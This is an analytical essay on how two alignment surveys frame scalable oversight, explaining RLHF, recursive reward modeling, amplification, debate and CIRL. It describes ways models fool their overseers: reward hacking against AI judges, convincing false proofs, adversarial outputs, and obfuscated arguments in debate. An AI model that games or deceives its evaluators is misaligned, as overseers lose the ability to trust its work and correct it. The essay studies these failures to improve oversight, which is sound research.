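# How the Peking University and Chinese Academy of Sciences alignment surveys frame scalable oversight, and whether they shaped later research

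## The two surveys and the supervision problem they address

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Two long surveys, written mainly in China, describe the field and its most important problems. The Peking University survey, *AI Alignment* by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (October 2023), covers everything from training methods to government regulation. The Academy survey, *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* by Cao and colleagues (June 2024), came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology company Alibaba, and covers only large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. People have to supervise AI systems, and both teams worry that the systems are becoming too capable for people to judge. Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight.

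The surveys set the agenda for later research only if they led someone to choose a different problem, and a citation does not show that they did. A doctoral student in Beijing who read one of them might have taken up a problem she would otherwise have passed over. She might also have taken it up anyway, because OpenAI was working on it or because her laboratory had run out of money for human labels, and then cited the survey out of habit. Her paper would look much the same in either case.

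### How human comparisons train a language model

A language model first learns to predict text. All later training is called post-training, and the Academy authors use "alignment" in roughly that sense. Post-training usually starts with good example answers, which the model learns to imitate. The standard next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score estimating how highly people would rate it as a response to the prompt. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly.

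The recipe relies on comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer or to grade one consistently on a scale. But reinforcement learning needs a score, so something has to turn choices into numbers. Most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives the answers y₁ and y₂ the rewards r₁ and r₂, then

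P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, people are equally likely to prefer either one. With a reward gap of 1, people are expected to prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, rising to about 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

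To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the labelled pairs, where r_w is the reward of the answer the person chose and r_l is the reward of the one they rejected. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Training therefore adjusts the scores until the predicted frequencies match people's choices as closely as the model allows.

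In the last stage, the language model maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Without the penalty, it tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. Suppose annotators compare two long mathematical proofs, a clumsy one that is correct and an elegant one with a mistake on the fourth page, and 73% prefer the elegant one. The reward model will learn to score the faulty proof about 1 point higher, and reinforcement learning will then produce more proofs like it. Hiring ten times as many annotators of the same skill would only make the estimate of this wrong gap more precise.

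### Where human judgment runs short

Human judgment is expensive, and a model in training can produce answers far faster than people can read them. A reward model lets a limited number of human choices stand in for a huge number of evaluations. According to the Peking University survey, a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others showed that training a separate reward model cuts the human interaction needed by about three orders of magnitude. But this doesn't help with tasks where even one careful human verdict is hard to get. Judging a summary of a novel requires reading the novel first, and someone reviewing a complicated piece of code may miss a flaw however long they look.

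The term "scalable oversight" first referred to the problem of supervising a system when thorough evaluation takes too much time to do often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, though the abstract calls it "scalable supervision". The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside a stray cellphone. The robot could settle doubtful cases by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot keep asking. The designer wants the robot to do work that a user would rate highly after inspecting it for a few hours. During training, however, there is only time to glance for visible dirt, and a robot that learns only from that glance may do well by hiding the mess under the rug.

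Amodei and colleagues mainly proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is evaluated on all of them. The agent has to learn which easily observed signals predict the real reward, and when they stop predicting it. As a simple first experiment, they suggested a standard pole-balancing task with the reward visible on a random 10% of attempts, to test whether the agent learns nearly as fast as when it sees every reward. They also discussed asking people for rules of thumb or overall statistics instead of individual judgments, and having a top-level agent delegate work to sub-agents and reward them for it. They did not suggest debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling, which the Peking University survey later classified as scalable oversight methods.

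In the 2016 version of the problem, a few hours of inspection will always produce a correct verdict. By 2022 the meaning had changed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the older definition with one from Samuel Bowman and colleagues, for whom the problem is supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. In that case, a few more hours of inspection may not be enough. If the problem is expense, the remedy is to use a fixed supply of good judgment more cleverly, across more cases, but if the problem is competence, someone has to produce better judgment than any unaided person has. Both surveys inherited both meanings. The Peking University survey lists cost and difficulty as separate challenges, while the Academy survey starts from the problem that human annotation cannot scale to models with more than human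 abilities.

The shift matters for tracing the surveys' influence, because a paper on cheaper labels and a paper on judging superhuman systems can both use the term "scalable oversight" and have little else in common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, as of October 2026, researchers had made progress in limited settings, but no frontier laboratory had been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. Any effect of the surveys on this topic is therefore more likely to show up in papers than in products.

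### Superalignment brings the problem into the news

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as the team's leaders. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured to date and gave them four years to solve the core technical problems. Its reasoning was the argument from competence: RLHF depends on people's ability to supervise AI, and people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so the method will not scale.

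The plan was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then to run it on vast amounts of computing power. To train that first system, OpenAI proposed using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and called this scalable oversight. Beside it stood a second line of work, on how models generalise from the tasks people can supervise to those they cannot. (The Academy authors' "automated alignment" is something else. They mean obtaining training signals with as little human intervention as possible, whoever or whatever does the research.)

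The South China Morning Post in Hong Kong reported OpenAI's pledge of computing power and its view that superintelligent AI could arrive within the decade. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. One of them said nobody had defined how to calculate the figure.

OpenAI's July announcement makes it harder to tell whether the surveys influenced later research. It came less than four months before the Peking University survey and eleven months before the Academy survey, so a Chinese researcher who turned to scalable oversight in 2024 could have got the idea from OpenAI without reading either survey.

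### Who wrote the surveys, and how they circulated

The Peking University survey has 24 authors, with Jiaming Ji and Tianyi Qiu listed first and Yaodong Yang and the senior computer scientist Wen Gao at or near the end. Most were at Peking University, with others at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California and in Hong Kong. The survey organizes the field around four objectives, abbreviated as RICE, and a repeating cycle of training and checking. It is long, and the part on scalable oversight starts about 25 pages in, with three of the four main divisions still to come. A companion website offers tutorials, collections of papers and blog posts, and a version of the survey has appeared in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*.

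The October 2023 survey was revised repeatedly until April 2025, which complicates any claim that it came first. For instance, the later text discusses a 2024 paper by Qiu and others on how reward models generalise, which the original version could not have included. Showing that the survey anticipated a line of research therefore requires checking which version contained the idea.

The framing also changed. The 2023 abstract by Ji and colleagues quotes the public statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The later English abstract drops the quotation and says only that risks from misalignment grow as systems become more capable. The statement still appears near the top of *对齐的理论、技术与评估 (Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)*, a 21-page Chinese version by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024), published in July 2024 in the proceedings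 of the Chinese National Conference on Computational Linguistics. Four of the original authors are listed on that version.

The authors wanted to recruit people to the field. In a post on the English-language forum LessWrong, also titled *AI Alignment*, they said they hoped the survey would be a good starting point for AI researchers new to the subject, and asked readers to point out missing references. One commenter particularly enjoyed the sections on scalable oversight for their succinct explanations of debate and recursive reward modeling, though many people on the forum already knew these ideas.

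Two of the co-authors came from outside the laboratories. Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI, which is a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, according to the Carnegie Council's profile *Brian Tse*. He is also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Kwan Yee Ng runs projects on international cooperation at Concordia AI. She previously worked on research projects at Peking University and held a fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the Bush China Foundation's profile *Kwan Yee Ng*. People like Tse and Ng could carry ideas between the English-speaking safety community and Beijing through conversations that citation counts would not capture.

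The Academy survey came from a different setting, a collaboration between a language-processing laboratory at the Academy's Institute of Software and researchers at Alibaba, which trains its own large language models. Boxi Cao, Keming Lu and Xinyu Lu are the first three of its 13 authors. They sorted methods by four sources of training signal, which suits engineers who need to know where their next batch of data will come from. Cao and colleagues posted the first version on 3 June 2024, a second on 17 July and a third on 3 September.

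Instead of a website for newcomers, they kept a public list of papers on GitHub, icip-cas' *Awesome Automated Alignment*. They also used it to announce a tutorial on the survey at the 2024 meeting of the computational linguistics conference that published the short Chinese version of the Peking University survey, so the two surveys shared at least one audience. Alibaba's researchers had models to train, which gave them a reason to look for substitutes for human labels regardless of any survey.

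## What the Peking University survey counts as alignment, and what it ranks first

*AI Alignment*, the Peking University survey, treats alignment as a matter of what a system is trying to do more than how well it can do it. A robot that fails to clean a room as its owner wanted is misaligned, and so is an agent that seeks power its designers never meant it to have. The definition includes government regulation but excludes deliberate misuse and negligence, though the survey recognises both as sources of risk. It notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition and describes its own broad one as an explicit choice.

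The Peking University survey defines alignment so broadly that almost any later paper on AI safety will match something in it, which makes its influence harder to test.

### The alignment cycle

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* arranges alignment work in a loop. It starts with alignment requirements, which specify the properties developers want, the settings in which they want them, and how to measure them. Forward alignment trains a system to meet those requirements. Backward alignment then checks how the trained system behaves in practice, sets rules for its development and use, and revises the requirements based on what the checks found. The revised requirements go into the next round of training, and the loop repeats until the system is sufficiently aligned.

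Suppose a company wants its chatbot to refuse to help make poisons, and tests this with a thousand English prompts. The company trains the chatbot until it refuses nearly all of them, but testers then find that it answers the same requests in Welsh. The company now has to add other languages to the requirement and train the chatbot again, and a regulator who reads the testers' report might add another condition.

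Each half of the loop has two parts, which the authors call pillars. Forward alignment consists of learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. In the first, which includes RLHF, researchers study how to give and use feedback on a system's behavior in response to a given input. In the second, they study whether a system still behaves well when its inputs change. One of the authors' examples is the video game CoinRun, in which an agent trained to collect a coin often runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin if someone has moved it. The agent still plays competently, but it has learned the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization.

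Backward alignment consists of assurance and governance. Assurance means gathering evidence about a system through safety tests, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) and interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Governance covers government rules, laboratories' own policies and outside audits. The survey includes governance because tests alone cannot reproduce the complexities of the real world.

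The Peking University survey calls for evaluation and regulation before, during and after training, and again after release, although the name "backward alignment" suggests that this work starts when training ends.

### Four objectives, and where oversight fits

The requirements draw on the four RICE objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. A robust system works reliably in many situations and under attack. This applies to its goals as well as its skills, so a chatbot is not robust if a cleverly worded prompt can get it to give harmful help. An interpretable system makes decisions and has intentions that people can understand, and its reasoning is truthful and hides nothing. A controllable system takes direction from people and lets them intervene. An ethical system respects moral standards and social norms, for instance by showing no bias against particular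 groups.

Ji and colleagues put the four objectives in no particular order and treat them as intermediate objectives that serve alignment. They wanted something broader than "helpful, honest and harmless", an older standard for AI assistants, and say they added controllability and robustness. Ethicality has the weakest basis of the four, because its summary definition appeals to global moral standards while another passage cites the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre for the view that modern society has no unified standard of value. The Chinese-language version of the survey keeps all four objectives.

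A large table in the English survey matches each research direction to the objectives it serves. The authors sort five frameworks under scalable oversight:

- RLxF extends RLHF by letting AI systems supply some or all of the feedback.
- In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a person works with copies of an AI, and a new AI learns to imitate the team.
- In recursive reward modeling (RRM), trained agents help people evaluate the next agent.
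- In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge.
- In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the AI starts out uncertain about what a person wants and tries to find out.

| Method | Robustness | Interpretability | Controllability | Ethicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, for comparison | secondary | – | primary | primary |
| RLxF | secondary | – | primary | primary |
| IDA | – | secondary | primary | – |
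| RRM | – | – | primary | – |
| Debate | – | secondary | primary | – |
| CIRL | secondary | secondary | primary | secondary |

The Peking University survey lists controllability as the only primary objective of IDA, RRM and debate. It defines controllability, one of its four alignment objectives, as scalable human oversight during training and corrigibility after release, which means that the system does not resist when people shut it down or change its goals.

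The fit is awkward, though, because a system that persuades an evaluator to accept a bad proof would still stop if told to, so nobody has lost control of it in the ordinary sense. The failure is one of truthfulness, which RICE puts under interpretability. The table gives interpretability only a secondary mark for IDA and debate, and no mark for RRM.

### Two reasons for scalable oversight

*AI Alignment* argues for scalable oversight on the familiar grounds that human supervision is expensive and some behavior is too complex for people to judge. It adds that putting people directly into the training loop slows training. Its examples of overly complex behavior include weather forecasts, which is an odd choice because anyone can check a forecast by waiting.

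The survey defines scalable oversight differently in different chapters. In the overview, it means giving high-quality feedback on systems with superhuman abilities, in situations that human evaluators cannot grasp. In the part on scalable oversight, its aim is to keep AI systems aligned with human intent even when they surpass human expertise. This second definition is close to the survey's definition of alignment as a whole, applied to the hardest case, so a researcher who adopted it could describe most work on future AI systems as scalable oversight.

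The survey presents the remedies only as promising directions that "may have not yet been implemented generally". Its introduction also describes OpenAI's Superalignment plan as a potential solution, so even readers who first learned about scalable oversight from the survey would have encountered OpenAI's version of the problem there.

### What comes first

Readers have to infer the priorities of *AI Alignment* from its wording and its conclusion, which point to somewhat different priorities. The overview calls scalable oversight "an outstanding challenge" within learning from feedback and discusses it before the other challenge it names, how to give feedback about ethics. The survey's LessWrong announcement gives scalable oversight as its example of learning from feedback and interpretability as its example of assurance, but gives no examples for the other two pillars. On this evidence,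 the survey places scalable oversight at or near the top of the priorities for anyone training a system.

The survey's conclusion uses different headings. By spring 2024 it listed three key challenges: learning human intent from rich modalities, building trustworthy tools for assurance, and deciding which values AI systems should have and how to instill them (value elicitation and value implementation). Scalable oversight falls under the first. According to the survey, a key challenge in scalable oversight is the underspecificity of human intent, meaning that many different intentions fit the same feedback.

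The survey illustrates this with an AI system that has to prove or refute a mathematical hypothesis for an evaluator who can be fooled by a sophisticated false proof. Training then favours convincing proofs, whether or not they are correct. The survey attributes this to binary feedback, which carries little information about what the evaluator wants. It recommends richer input, such as detailed written comments and real-time interaction, and suggests that AI systems might eventually learn from participating in society in physical form.

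The authors argue that nothing in a reward model's training makes it interpret feedback using what its underlying language model has already learned from the enormous amount of text about what people want, much of which makes clear that they dislike being tricked. RLHF could even rewire the parts of the network that represent human intent to serve manipulation instead. The authors think almost any alignment method can be described by how the model learns intent in a way that guides its reading of later feedback, what human-like assumptions it starts with, and how the method keeps the learner, which may itself be a powerful AI system, from being misaligned.

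This diagnosis is only partly convincing. Richer feedback reveals more of what the evaluator thinks, but the evaluator in the example is wrong. Someone who missed the mistake on page four may praise the proof at length, and the reward model will learn from that praise. Written comments do help if the evaluator half-noticed something, such as a step that seemed too quick, because a simple preference would not record it. They might also help if the model used them together with what it had learned about mathematics to predict that the evaluator would have objected had she seen the flaw, but this requires the model to judge the proof better than she did. That would resemble weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels performs better than the weaker model.

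The survey returns to the limits of human judgment when it discusses values. It describes democratic input, which means collecting preferences from a large, representative sample of people instead of a few annotators. One obstacle is that 33% of the world's population has no internet access. Another is that human feedback becomes much less useful once a system reasons better than the people judging it. The survey therefore also suggests building in more abstract principles, such as treating similar cases alike, or imitating how people reflect on and revise their moral views. Both approaches still rely on human data, but they depend less on people's ability to judge particular answers.

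Scalable oversight ranks first among the problems of training, but the list of challenges at the end is not organized around it. A student who read only the conclusion would have been more likely to find a thesis topic in feedback formats or moral values than in debate.

The survey closes by recommending four traits for the field to keep or develop, none of which favours a particular method of oversight. The first is open-ended exploration, because much of the discussion of alignment rests on classic works that predate large language models, and some of the old problems may turn out to matter less than new ones. This advice also applies to IDA, RRM and debate, which all go back to papers from 2018. The second is combining concern about future systems with work on present ones, since very advanced systems may be far off or only a few years away. The third is producing research that policymakers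 can use, such as evaluations for extreme risks and ways for developers to make verifiable claims about their systems. The fourth is giving more attention to moral values and to settings where many AI systems deal with many people, with help from game theory and social simulation.

### Forward and backward instead of inner and outer

When the survey appeared, researchers often divided alignment into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the specified task, such as the reward a designer writes down, matches what the designer wants. Inner alignment means that the system's behavior reflects that specification and not some other goal. *AI Alignment* reports criticisms that people use the terms to mean different things and that the division creates needless difficulty by singling out problems that nobody has to solve to succeed.

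The categories in the Peking University survey are meant to correspond to work people do at particular stages of a system's life. Learning from feedback roughly replaces outer alignment, and learning under distribution shift roughly replaces inner alignment. Assurance and governance cover topics that the older outer/inner split left out.

The new scheme is easier to use for planning a laboratory's work, because each category comes with methods attached, but it is less clear about why systems fail. One of the survey's examples of goal misgeneralization is a system that learns to win approval by any means, because during training this looked the same as following people's real intentions. The persuasive false proof is much the same kind of failure, yet the survey puts the approval-seeking system under distribution shift and the false proof under feedback. Techniques also cross categories. Red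 teaming counts as assurance, but it is also a central part of adversarial training, which counts as forward alignment. When the survey discusses the difficulties of recursive reward modeling, it goes back to the terms outer and inner alignment.

Later papers also interpret forward and backward alignment in different ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) stays close to the original, with training and design on the forward side and monitoring, adversarial evaluation and governance on the backward side. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) separates them by timing: forward alignment happens before deployment, and backward alignment changes a trained model's parameters during or after deployment. By that definition, retraining a chatbot that is already on sale is backward alignment, whereas the Peking University survey would class it as alignment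 training, which is on the forward side. The paper acknowledges that the original distinction is often less strict than its own. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes backward alignment as passive evaluation that should become an engineering practice, although in the original cycle it already feeds revised requirements back into training.

The three papers show that the survey's vocabulary spread and was still in use more than two years later, though its meaning changed in two of them.

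### How the survey changed

An early version of the survey introduces the RICE objectives before the alignment cycle. The January 2024 revision starts with the risks and causes of misalignment, then explains the cycle and then the objectives.

A more important change was to the conclusion, which in January 2024 contained a short summary and the four traits. The three key challenges, including the false proof, appear in a later version that cites a paper from April 2024, and a German library catalogue dates its entry for *AI Alignment* to May 2024. Someone who read the survey in its first two months would have learned that scalable oversight was an outstanding challenge, but would not have seen the later conclusion's call to learn human intent from rich modalities. A project on richer feedback that was already under way in January 2024 therefore cannot have started from that passage. The authors'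 own work in progress may instead have influenced the conclusion.

The spring text also adds a part on collective values and on using alignment techniques to support governance. Its list of theoretical topics is shorter and no longer includes decision theory or open-source game theory, which studies agents that can read each other's code. The catalogue entry lists a 25th author, Yingshan Lei.

The spring 2024 text has the same five scalable oversight frameworks as the January one. Weak-to-strong generalization is not among them, even though OpenAI had announced research in July 2023 on how models generalize beyond human supervision. Weak-to-strong generalization could not have become a sixth framework until the next revision in April 2025, ten months after the Academy survey appeared.

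## Amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate as the Peking University survey explains them

Four of the five oversight frameworks in *AI Alignment* give a human judge help from AI. The fifth, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, instead tries to remove the AI system's incentives to deceive the judge. For amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate, Ji and colleagues summarize proposals that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2018. The original papers are more specific about what anyone had built.

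### Feedback from AI systems, or from people with AI help

In the all-AI version of RLxF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), people write a list of criteria and then do little else. The survey's main example is a 2022 method by Yuntao Bai and others. Developers use hostile test prompts to provoke bad answers from a model, have the model criticise and rewrite those answers according to the criteria, and fine-tune it on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then judges how harmless another model's answers are. Those judgments are used to train a reward model, and the rest is ordinary RLHF. Bai and others wanted to fix the tendency of models trained on human feedback to dodge sensitive questions, but the method also needs fewer human labels. Ji and colleagues cite a later comparison on summarization, in which human evaluators rated models trained on AI feedback almost the same as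 those trained on human feedback.

RLAIF addresses the expense of judging outputs much better than the difficulty of judging them correctly. An AI judge that misses a mistake in a proof will reward the faulty proof every time, and the model in training gets many attempts to discover what the judge misses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the only judge. The share of correct answers rose at first, then fell while the judge's scores kept climbing.

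Using a better judge may only change how models trick it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares AI judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored much higher when a separate "gold-standard" judge evaluated them. But they earned those scores by learning to produce adversarial outputs, which also did well on a popular public benchmark.

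The mixed version of RLxF keeps a person as the judge and gives her an AI assistant. In one of the three early experiments the survey relies on here, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People judging the later summaries could work from the earlier ones, so they gave feedback quickly without having read the book. The final summaries were sensible, and about 5% of them matched the quality of human-written ones. However, someone who sees only the summaries can't tell when the model has left out something important, such as a clue in chapter two that the ending depends on.

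In the second experiment, William Saunders and others (2022) showed people critiques written by a model, which helped them find flaws they might have missed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds that, in that line of work, critics sometimes invent problems, and larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Scaling up a model therefore makes the overseer's job harder but also improves the critic that helps the overseer, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

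The third is Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, the source of the newer definition of scalable oversight. They used sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a model and try to match the judgment of experts. Participants could only chat with an unreliable assistant, a method the researchers considered a trivial baseline. Even so, the participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they had done unaided.

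Ji and colleagues call the RLxF methods elementary instances of IDA. These methods split a large problem into smaller ones and use AI on the pieces, but they don't keep repeating the process.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out a loop that runs roughly like this:

1. Start with an untrained agent, X.
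2. Amplify: a person takes a question, splits it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of X, and combines the replies into an answer.
3. Distil: train X to give that answer directly, without the person or the other copies.
4. Go back to step 2 with the improved X.

At first X's replies are useless, so the person answers whatever she can alone, and X learns to copy those easy answers. She can then answer slightly harder questions by handing the easy parts to X, and X learns to copy those answers too. The standard for a good answer comes entirely from how the person splits questions and weighs the replies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines this process more briefly as continually training a model M to imitate Amp(M), where Amp(M) is a person answering a question with access to M.

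The survey is inconsistent about the starting point. Its prose begins with an agent that already mirrors the person's decisions at close to human level, while its pseudocode begins with a random agent, as Christiano and colleagues do. The two versions are nearly the same after one round, because a random agent gives the person no useful help and the person decides as they would alone.

One of the five toy tasks in the 2018 experiments shows how X improves. A shuffling rule, σ, sends each number from 1 to 64 to some number in the same range, and the task is to find where a given number ends up after, for example, 32 applications. The overseer can look up only one application at a time, so it gets two applications by looking up twice. For four, it asks X for the result of two applications, then asks X for two more from there. In symbols, σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). Once X can do four in one step, the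 overseer can use it to get eight, then 16, then 32, without anyone ever showing X a correct answer to the hard question.

On these tasks, IDA learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the overseer was a short computer program, not a person. The experiments show that the loop can be stable when the overseer splits up questions reliably. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

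The survey adds the condition that the distillation step should use "narrow" training, meaning imitation or frequent feedback on whether each choice was reasonable. An agent rewarded only for the final outcome may find brilliant but unforeseen strategies, including some that nobody wanted. Narrow training keeps X closer to human behavior but limits what it can do, so the gains in ability have to come from the team.

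The survey illustrates iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) with AlphaZero, a game-playing system that starts with random moves, plays against itself and trains on the games. The comparison works for capability but much less well for alignment, because the rules of Go determine who won and IDA has no such external objective. Christiano and colleagues call this the key difference between IDA and AlphaZero. The survey also cites Gato, a model that combines the skills of several expert systems, as evidence that distillation works with current techniques, but notes that Gato has no safe way of doing either amplification or distillation.

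### Recursive reward modeling

In IDA the person and her helpers have to produce an answer worth copying. In recursive reward modeling they only have to grade one. The loop in Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, is:

1. Train agent A₁ with ordinary reward modeling, using feedback from an unaided person.
2. Have A₁ help the person evaluate work on a harder task, for instance by summarising it or checking part of it.
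3. Train a reward model on her evaluations, and train agent A₂ to score well on it.
4. Have A₂ help her evaluate the next agent, and so on.

The survey's version is the same, except that its numbering starts at A₀. A₁'s task as a helper has to be simpler and narrower than the task A₂ is learning. Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write fantasy novels, with helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Few people could write the novel, but most educated people could do any of the helpers' jobs.

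Ji and colleagues use city planning as an example. An agent, A, has to design a whole city, and no single person can tell whether the plan is good. Another agent, B, handles traffic, which is also complicated, so B needs helpers of its own. The survey doesn't specify the person's role, so the last column of the table below takes it from Leike and colleagues, who have the user give feedback at every level.

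| Agent, in order of training | What it does | Who helps evaluate it | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road checkers | Check that road widths meet safety standards and allow for different kinds of transport | Nobody | Whether each check is right |
| Road-width, traffic-flow and public-transport agents | Assess one part of a traffic plan each | The road checkers and their equivalents | Whether each assessment is sound |
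| Traffic agent, B | Assesses the traffic side of the city plan | The three agents above | How to weigh safety against speed, for example |
| City planner, A | Designs the city | B, and similar agents for housing and public amenities | How to weigh the parts against each other, and the final rating |

The survey then compares the arrangement to a large corporation, in which the chief executive makes the final decision using recommendations from managers, who get recommendations from the teams below. Leike and colleagues use the same comparison, but their managers evaluate the people who report to them and adjust their pay. The survey's wording obscures the fact that recursive reward modeling divides up the work of evaluation, because a company that passes recommendations upwards is dividing up the planning instead.

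The city example also shows where the method can break. If none of the agents evaluates drainage, A's reward doesn't depend on it, so nothing constrains how A designs it. Leike and colleagues therefore require the list of parts to be exhaustive, and suggest having one agent propose the list while another looks for omissions. Parts that each pass evaluation can still conflict, as when a road of safe width cuts a school off from the houses it serves. The survey also notes that many faults in a city appear only after years of use. A hierarchy of agents can forecast those faults but can't inspect a city that doesn't exist yet, and the person has no quick way to tell whether a confident forecast is a good one.

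As the hierarchy grows, the person does a smaller share of the evaluating and has to trust the agents with more of the detail. But she never has to demonstrate anything. The survey considers this the method's main strength, because people find feedback easier to give than demonstrations and may give it more reliably.

### Debate

In debate, two agents answer the same question and take turns making statements. A judge then reads the transcript and picks a winner. One agent gains exactly what the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers train both agents on the verdicts.

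*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One agent writes a long, complicated change to a program, and a second agent, the critic, claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first agent defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes a single step that relies on an outside library. The first agent cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without having to understand the rest of the change.

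A theorem supports this hope. Under perfect play, a judge who can only do quick checks could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The experimental support was much thinner. The original paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), reports only a basic experiment with MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and presents debate in ordinary language only as a proposal.

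The survey says debate depends on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood, and that this isn't always the case. The judge may not understand the concepts. The question may be too large to show the judge, like a 10-gigapixel image, or a good answer may run to a hundred pages. Training may also cycle, with the agents improving on one property, such as honesty, while getting worse on another. For a robot that would need a debate about every movement, the survey suggests training a model to predict the human verdict, which brings back the reward model and its errors.

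Ji and colleagues offer 2023 work by Yilun Du and others as a practical example of debate, and infer from it that debates tend to converge on a single answer, right or wrong. But in that kind of debate, several models discuss a question and then vote. Elasky and colleagues point out that this differs from arguing before a judge who has to decide which debater is correct.

The survey mentions obfuscated arguments only in passing, but they later became a central problem for the theory of debate. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the flaw, even when both know there must be one. This had already happened in experiments by Beth Barnes. Barnes had also introduced cross-examination, which the survey describes. It lets a debater go back to an earlier claim, question the opponent about it, and show the judge the exchange. This deters debaters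 from contradicting their earlier arguments, but it doesn't solve the problem of a flaw that neither side can find.

Theorists have since looked for rules that avoid the problem. The original framework assumed that an honest debater could do an exponential amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check, so they lose the advantage of focusing on one disputed step.

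Prover-estimator debate recovers some of that advantage. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw himself. Alice must then pick a subclaim whose probability he has got wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably show that any one of them is unreasonable. The drawback is that Alice can win with a correct argument only if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims would not overturn the conclusion, a condition called stability. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly and had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed.

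### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In CIRL, a person and a machine share a reward function, but only the person knows it. The machine keeps a range of guesses about the function's parameters and narrows them down by watching the person and asking her questions. A system that is certain of its objective can gain by tampering with feedback or manipulating whoever gives it, but a machine in CIRL would only spoil its one source of information about its goal by manipulating the person.

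CIRL works only if the machine has an accurate model of how people's behavior reveals what they want. Some versions assume that people teach the machine optimally, and the survey reports that other researchers reject this assumption as unrealistic. CIRL may also give a person who can't see the mistake in the proof a more cooperative assistant, but it doesn't make her better at judging the assistant's work.

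### Is checking easier than doing?

The survey describes RLHF as recursive reward modeling without the recursion, and recursive reward modeling as IDA with a reward model in place of imitation. The drawback of using a reward model is that the agent may learn something less narrow than the human behavior it was meant to copy. The survey adds that IDA, recursive reward modeling and debate all rely on the principle that evaluating a piece of work can be easier than producing it.

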